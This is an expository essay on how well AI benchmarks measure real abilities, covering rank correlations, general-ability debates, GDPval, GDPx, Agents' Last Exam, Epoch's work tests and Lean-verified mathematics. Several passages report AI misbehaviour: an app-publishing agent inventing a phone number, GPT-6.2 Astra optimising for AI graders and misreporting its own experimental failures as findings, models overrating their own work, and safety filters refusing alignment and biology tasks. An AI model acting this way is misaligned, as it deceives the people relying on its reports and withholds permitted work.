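These figures are approximate. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

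The missing definitions matter because people can mean different things by the same word. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its mathematics with a person's. The missing statistics matter because a small lead can be luck, as can happen on Chatbot Arena.

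More than a third of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on such an exam won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

The reviewers also examined GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, in detail. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and reported results over several runs. But they said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which a single score can't separate. A wrong answer could also come from an arithmetic mistake. The creators gave their model a calculator, but other testers might not, so the reviewers suggested letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and having the scoring program calculate the result. They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid for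 school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

A benchmark may measure its target even if its creators never checked, just as an untested thermometer may be accurate. So Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless" doesn't follow from the review. Someone has to look at the scores to find out whether a benchmark measures its target.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

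Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent evidence), and their rankings should match a knowledge benchmark's less closely (discriminant evidence).

Researchers usually measure agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

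The next table shows invented correlations between four benchmarks. Two are labeled as tests of reasoning and two as tests of knowledge. Each pair has one multiple-choice test and one test with written answers.

| Pair of benchmarks | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, different format (2 pairs) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Different label, same format (2 pairs) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
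| Different label, different format (2 pairs) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Average for same label minus average for different labels | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

In case 1 the labels are informative. The same models do well on both reasoning tests, and they aren't always the models that know the most. In case 3 the format matters more than the label, so the tests may mainly measure how well a model handles multiple choice or writes an answer.

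Case 2 is harder to interpret. The two reasoning tests agree well with each other, but they agree just as well with the knowledge tests, so we have no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different things in these models.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Real capability benchmarks look like case 2. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the ability or safety property its creators said it measured. The reasoning group included questions from the American law school admission test, and the knowledge group included questions from medical licensing exams.

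The researchers first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models gave their answers in the expected form. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

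Desai and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. For capability labels, they subtracted the average correlation between benchmarks with different labels from the average between benchmarks with the same label. The difference was 0.00. It was −0.01 for models released before October 2024 and 0.00 for later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain the result.

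This calculation leaves out summarisation, the only capability whose benchmarks were distinct from the others. The scoring method may explain that difference, because only the summarisation tests scored a model by counting the word pairs its output shared with a reference text.

The researchers got a similar result from individual answers. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimated the chance of a right answer as

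1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>).

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question as the opponent. The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest, first with one θ per model for a pair of benchmarks and then with a separate θ for each benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, separate values should help most when a pair had one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark. They measured accuracy by how often the formula predicted a higher chance of success for a right answer than for a wrong one. Separate values improved this measure by only 0.011 for mixed pairs, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

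This may be partly because they told models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, which leaves many models no room to work through a problem in writing. A reasoning test may then measure knowledge more than reasoning.

Safety benchmarks had a different problem, since those with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of poor construction, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But they did find one clearly misleading label, on a popular bias benchmark called BBQ. One of its questions, for example, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

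They also report that the scoring method predicted agreement better than the label did, as in case 3. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because scoring method and label almost coincided. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks they compared, only refusal benchmarks used another language model as the judge. The researchers could separate the effects of scoring method and label mainly through one multiple-choice refusal test.

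### Why scores rise together

A difference of zero doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Height and weight are correlated in children, but they are different traits. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for a general ability that could raise scores on every benchmark, whatever else each one measures.

Psychologists use the term *g*, or general intelligence, for what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) stresses that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. By this definition, a long list of things a model can do doesn't show that it has general intelligence.

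Models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. The higher correlation within categories gives the labels a little support, unlike the result of zero. But some of the correlations come from as few as five models, and with five models chance alone produces a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

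Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single combination of benchmark scores captures about half of the variation between models, which could be explained in two ways. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, mathematics, coding and other abilities each take separate work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

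The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern. Some models were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme examples were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become outstanding at mathematics as a by-product. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Heavy spending on specialised training data would also fit the contingent world, but such training might improve other abilities too.

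Release dates can produce a strong correlation by themselves. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores for writing and arithmetic are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The next generation is 30 points better at both. If we pool equal numbers of old and new models, the difference between generations adds a variance of 15² = 225 to each score and the same amount to their covariance. The correlation is then

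225 / (100 + 225) ≈ 0.69,

although knowing how well a model writes tells us nothing about its arithmetic once we know its generation. Epoch AI warns about this effect, since one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

Kearns found that the dominant factor in results from a large public leaderboard was mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in each model. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) later reported that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the agreement between tests therefore remains after accounting for size.

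Scores that rise with a model's size and release date can still reflect real improvement. Older children read better and run faster than younger ones, and they have improved at both, but that doesn't show that reading and running are one ability, or that reading lessons make children run faster.

### A structural and a predictive test

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that general test scores miss. He took results for 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of them, which he calls economic, imitate professional tasks or work done with software tools. Only 96 model configurations (models at particular settings) had scores on all 12. He set his hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

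The structural test used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain the correlations. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, or 79% of the total. The second accounted for only 0.91 of a benchmark, while random numbers in a table of the same shape can produce a factor of 1.57. By the rule Zhu had chosen, only the first was large enough to keep. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, even after he adjusted every score for release date.

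For the predictive test, he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, once using a plain average of those scores and once using three factors. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, so the scores contain more than one kind of information.

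The tests disagree partly because they set different standards. The structural test needs a second factor large enough to stand out from noise, which is difficult with 96 configurations. The predictive test needs only a small, consistent reduction in error. An ability could easily be too weak for the structural test to detect and still improve predictions.

They also answer different questions. Three factors improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks by at least as much as for the four economic ones, so the gain isn't specific to paid work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he kept the other three among the predictors. He says he did not hide all four together, which he would have had to do to find out whether they share something that academic tests miss. Three factors improved predictions with linear formulas, which fitted best, but made them worse with decision trees.

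Neither the structural test nor the predictive test showed a separate ability for paid work. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so someone who chooses a model from a ranking that spans several years is partly choosing by age. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time.

### What a correlation leaves out about work

Even a perfect correlation between test scores and job performance doesn't show how well a model does the job. For example, five models could score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a legal exam and handle 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of real cases, respectively, without a serious mistake. The correlation would be exactly 1, and the exam would identify the best model, but that model would still make a serious mistake in nine out of ten cases.

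The accuracy a system needs also depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%.

A correlation also describes only the models that developers have built so far. If scores rise together because developers work on everything at once, the correlation can break as soon as one of them trains mainly for the exam. If the only way to raise the exam score is to make the model better at everything, the correlation would hold. We can't tell from benchmark scores which explanation is right, so we can't tell from them how far to trust the correlation for the next model.

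Finally, benchmark scores can agree because all the tests leave out the same thing. If every test supplies the relevant facts, as the bar exam does, the scores can be highly correlated without revealing that a model never asks for missing information. Zhu acknowledges a similar limit in his own tests, which can't show whether scores predict performance on real professional tasks, because even his economic benchmarks are only stand-ins for those tasks.

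*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring breadth directly instead of looking for a hidden ability. It defines a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks that matter, weighted by how often each occurs. It supports this proposal with charts in which models that do better on ARC-AGI don't reliably do better on practical tasks or in votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The charts are weak evidence, since visitors' votes are a doubtful measure of usefulness, but the definition doesn't depend on them. An employer can use the definition without deciding whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right.

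It does require a list of the tasks and how often each comes up. Nobody has such a list for language understanding, which was the original objection to GLUE. But a law firm can make one for its own work by reviewing what its junior lawyers did last year.

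## 2025–2026: Tests move to whole pieces of work

A law firm that has listed its junior lawyers' tasks can test a model on some of them, but it must first decide how much information to provide. It could supply a clean statement of the facts, as bar examiners do, or the client's whole folder, with the important letter among hundreds of others. From 2025, researchers built both kinds of test and increasingly used them on agents that could work for hours.

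### What changes when the context is missing

If the task statement contains all the facts needed, the candidate only has to use them. Otherwise the candidate must also notice that something is missing, work out where it might be, and judge whether the version they find is current, since a folder may hold three drafts of the same contract. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot afterwards, because a memo based on the wrong draft can still be well written and correctly argued.

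Small error rates also compound. Suppose a memo depends on ten facts in ten separate files, and a model finds each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will find all ten in only about 35% of its attempts (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If it never makes a mistake once it has the facts, it will succeed every time the tester supplies them, but only about 35% of the time when it has to find them itself.

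The 35% is the better guide to how the model would do alone in an office, but it is harder to interpret because a bad memo can come from poor searching or poor reasoning. Barros and colleagues could separate these causes because they asked GPT-4 about the same burned house three times, with more help each time. A tester could separate them for a folder of documents by running every task twice, once with the key facts attached.

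### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on real work products such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

Epoch AI explains that a human specialist sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human expert, and ranks them. When the test launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

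The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair really is better, and every grader picks it with the same probability q, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives q ≈ 0.82. A model whose work was better every time would therefore win only about 82% of its comparisons. The real situation is messier, because graders can declare a tie and OpenAI counts ties in the model's favour, but a score in the low eighties may already be close to the most that this method can register. Many people also quote results from a version called GDPval-AA, in which, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a language model does the grading.

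SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, objects that GDPval prompts give the model every detail it needs, according to the business website Under30CEO. This is slightly overstated, since some tasks also come with files to read, but someone has already chosen those files. OpenAI's own experiments support the objection, because its models did better when their prompts contained more context.

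### GDPx

SemiAnalysis published its alternative, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. Despite its name, GDPx isn't a sample of the economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they left out industries such as government and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere.

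In the finance tasks, the model works on a mock private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. It has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would. Under30CEO reports that each task has a default time limit of eight hours, that results are averaged over three attempts, and that every domain counts equally.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the launch, with 12.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 16.4%.

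The most striking results were in law and finance, where Kan and colleagues write that almost every model scored exactly 0. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, adds that Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to score above zero in finance, and that none did in law.

Models that scored zero may still have gotten some of the work right, because SemiAnalysis grades law and finance as all or nothing by default. A model that finds nine of the ten facts it needs gets the same mark as one that finds none. Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit when they wanted to tell the models apart in these domains.

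The zeros also come from few tasks, about 19 if law has an average share of the 206. A model with a true success rate of 15% would fail all 19 about one time in twenty if its three attempts at each task always had the same outcome. If the attempts were independent, a model with a success rate of about 5% would fail them all equally often. Either way, a firm shouldn't leave such work to a model without supervision, but the result doesn't establish that the models are incapable of legal work.

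SemiAnalysis also wanted the tasks to be hard. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time, and to check that the tasks are hard for the right reasons. Low scores were therefore part of the design, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam.

GPT-5.4's 83.0% on GDPval and the 12.0% on GDPx come from different tasks, scoring methods and models, so the difference can't be attributed to context. On GDPval a model only has to match one human expert's work, and nobody knows how many of those experts would have earned full marks on GDPx.

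### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam* to cover more of the economy and to do without human graders. More than 250 specialists helped develop the benchmark, contributing projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. By June 2026 it had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The researchers made only about a tenth of the tasks public, to limit contamination.

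The agent works on a virtual computer with the software installed. It receives the input files and a description of the task, but not the specialist's own solution. Scripts do most of the scoring, and one check often decides whether the rest count. In a machining task, for example, an agent that sends the cutting tool into a collision gets zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the surface matches the specification. The researchers use a language model as judge only where they have to, such as for video clips, and ask it only narrow yes-or-no questions.

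Automatic scoring restricts what the test can include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing definite to check. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a script can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's, though this means the agent no longer has to design a game.

The best system in June was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's coding agent. It earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks, although it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work.

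| Tier | Tasks | Full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

No system got full marks on more than 2.6% of the tasks in the hardest tier, or one in 38. But Sun and colleagues describe that tier as the tasks on which most agents score 0%. If they sorted the tasks partly by how agents had done, scores near zero were inevitable.

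Scores on legal work also depend on whether a test gives partial credit. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 50–55% on the business and legal tasks, months before stronger models scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx. Readers can evidently infer very little about a test's difficulty from the fact that it covers law.

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Agents in general also avoided specialist software. A graphical program was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used one and wrote scripts instead. The researchers attribute this to a lack of professional knowledge. Agents may also favor scripts because developers train them on a great deal of programming.

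Later models do better, but their results are hard to compare with June's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 with partial credit, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The exclusion probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. Full marks on all nine would have closed the gap only if Fable averaged below about 25% on the other 113, and its predecessor had already averaged more than that in June.

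### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's test covered far less of the economy, but its graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task.

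The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria first, so a 65% score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automation.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to carry out a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In an exam question about the same experiment, the examiner would have stated the limit or asked whether it was high enough, but in this task nobody drew Astra's attention to it.

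In November, Epoch ran its tests again on six models, two of them new. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so they can't yet be trusted to grade these tasks.

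The 17-point gap is evidence that the index misses something that matters for work at Epoch. The gap comes from only a handful of tasks, so a different selection might have made it smaller. But comparing each model with its predecessor shows that the other work tests disagree with Epoch's too.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | 9.6% → 19.3% | 8.5% → 16.4% |
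| Epoch's work | 65% → 65% | 65% → 82% |

OpenAI's model doubled its score on GDPx but made no progress on Epoch's test, if the October and November rounds are comparable. It scores higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPx and Agents' Last Exam but lower on Epoch's test.

Grading may be one reason, because scripts do most of it on Agents' Last Exam and people do it at Epoch. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the pattern, because a model like that would do best where the instructions are exact and a computer checks the result.

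### Good answers that people couldn't use

In all these tests the model produces a finished piece of work. But a model is often meant to help a person make a decision, and the quality of its answers may be a poor measure of how much it helps.

Andrew Bean, first author of the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctors' descriptions of everyday medical situations. The participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

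| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group, and the transcripts help explain why. Many participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on correct suggestions. Wording also mattered. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

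The researchers also tried replacing the participants with language models playing patients, which would make testing much cheaper. These simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who relied on them would have missed most of the problem. The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe it more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But a developer can't test for that with medical exam questions, because those state the symptoms.

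METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar gap in programming. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it asked maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review repairs that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests.

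The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had already adopted, and METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would have. The result shows that passing the tests isn't enough to meet the maintainers' standard, but the agents might have met it on a second try.

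In METR's best-known study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Explaining to a model what they already knew about the projects, and then checking its work, took time.

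That finding is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most.

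### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In the medical trial and the study of maintainers, scores made models look more useful than they were, but benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 7.2% of tasks when it ran in Codex and on 20.5% when it ran in OpenClaw, another program for running agents. In general, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of program. Kan and colleagues warn that safety filters lowered the overall GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the models sometimes couldn't attempt tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Such refusals matter to a company that needs help with biology, but they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

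Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations," in which researchers give an agent one long task in the real world, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and study its records in detail. Kapoor's team wanted to know whether an agent could get through the bureaucracy of publishing software, so they told one to write a simple iPhone app and put it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw on a Mac with its own e-mail and developer accounts.

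An AI agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way of checking, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

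People had to step in five times. In four cases the agent was not at fault, because Apple's rules required a person or OpenClaw had crashed. In the fifth, the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier. A benchmark with a fixed script might have recorded a failure at the first obstacle.

The records also showed that when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it. A pass mark would have hidden this. Kapoor and colleagues suspect they encouraged it by telling the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the finished app despite its faults, including a sound switch that did nothing, so even a real company's approval is only a rough measure of quality.

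One success is strong evidence that an agent can do something but weak evidence of how often it will, since an agent that succeeds only one time in five could still succeed in a single trial. Apple also raised no objections, so the researchers never saw how the agent would deal with a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such experiments are hard to repeat and can't rank models, but the experiments are meant to give early warning. The team told Apple about the results four weeks before making them public, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

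### Gigerenzer's stable worlds

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty. Chess and Go are his model cases, and research-level mathematics, where the rules never change, would now be another.

The work tests support the part of this claim about well-defined tasks better than the part about stability. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. But instability can't explain the low scores on GDPx or Agents' Last Exam. The 2,000 files about the snack company don't change while the model reads them, and every task in Agents' Last Exam starts from the same state. These worlds are as stable as a chessboard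 but much less well defined, because nobody has told the model which facts matter.

The agent in the app experiment succeeded in the real world, where Apple could have changed its mind. This is only mild evidence against Gigerenzer, because Apple's procedure, though slow, follows published rules. A fair test of his claim about stability would need tasks in which conditions change during the work, such as negotiating or advising a client whose story keeps changing.

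Gigerenzer's claim also compares machines with people, so a machine's low score alone can't support it. Most people would also do badly on a task involving 2,000 files about a private equity deal. Epoch's test is more useful here because employees are expected to meet its standard.

### Better proxies or only harder ones

The new tests are harder because they require finding the context, which is a real part of most jobs and which earlier benchmarks left out. This improves their content validity. Difficulty alone does not make a test a better proxy. For example, printing the bar exam in tiny type would lower scores without making it a better measure of legal skill.

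These tests still leave out much of what the lawyer in the roofing dispute had to do. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent has only the task description and the files, so it can't ring the client to ask about a licence. Every task also needs a result that somebody can check against a reference or a list of criteria, which favours work with a definite answer. Such tasks are also the easiest to train for. According to Tamindir, the 14 companies that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI developers. They know what good tasks look like, but they can also sell developers similar tasks to train on. Rapid progress on GDPx may therefore reflect practice at searching mock offices as well as greater skill at real office work.

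The three tests do not agree on whether Astra or Fable is better, which is another reason to treat their results with caution. If all three measured a general ability to do professional work, they should rank these two leading models in the same order. Each may measure something real but different, in which case an employer should choose the test most like its own work and ignore the others.

Evidence that test scores predict performance at work would settle the matter, but there is still little of it. A researcher could give several models the same GDPx tasks, put the models to work in a number of firms, and check whether the scores predicted how much of each model's work the firms kept. Epoch has done something like this on a very small scale. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and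 Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The models' published average is lower as a result, because it excludes the one task on which they had clearly succeeded.

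## 2026: Open problems in mathematics become the test

Tests of office work are hard to score because nobody can list everything that makes a memo good. Mathematics seems to avoid this problem because a computer can check the result, and it is as difficult as any work people do. In *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), Strogatz recalled Deep Blue's victory and wondered whether computers might one day out-think mathematicians too. By 2026, OpenAI's models had saturated the company's mathematics benchmarks, so it gave them more unsolved problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

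Mathematics has also taken over the role that chess had in Shannon's dilemma. AI companies have spent heavily on the idea that proving theorems mechanically is the key to general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Many mathematicians distrust this inference, and in June 2026 they issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* reports the declaration's warning that developers misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning.

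### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs. Suppose you want to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. You first define n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. You then state the theorem and supply the steps:

n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The last expression has the required form, with 2k² + 2k in place of k. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Until the proof is finished, Lean displays what remains to be proved and the user chooses the next step. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that mathematicians said working this way felt like playing a video game.

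Lean's kernel can check proofs that no person could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and a day later had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

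People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If someone mistakenly defined "odd" as n = 2k, Lean would still accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", but the proof would be about even numbers.

The written paper can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the 166-page paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

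Finally, bugs can occur outside the kernel. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a function that gave one result by Lean's logical definition and another when compiled. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days, and listing the proof's assumptions would have revealed an extra one.

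### Mathematics and chess compared

| | Chess | An open problem, with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed |
| Information | Both players see the whole board | The problem is fully stated, but the ideas needed may be in an obscure paper or not exist yet |
| Form of answer | One of about 30 legal moves | An argument of any length, which may introduce new concepts |
| Scoring | Checkmate settles the result | The kernel accepts or rejects the proof |
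| Repetition | Any number of games | Any number of attempts, until somebody succeeds |
| Value of a success | A won game | A new theorem |

Exact rules and scoring help a machine in mathematics as they do in chess. A developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs and train it on those that Lean accepts. But a program can't try every possible argument the way Deep Blue tried every move, and it can't evaluate a partial proof by anything like counting pieces.

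Unlike with an exam question, the examiner also doesn't know the answer to an open problem and so can't have leaked it. But a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. The model had found published solutions that he had missed, as SoylentNews recounts.

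When the result is new, though, an open problem is a much better test than chess or the bar exam, because mathematicians wanted the theorem itself, while a client gains nothing from a lawyer's exam score. Solving one is direct evidence that AI can solve open problems. It becomes a proxy only when someone uses it to infer a wider ability, such as reasoning well about a client's roof.

### Two results

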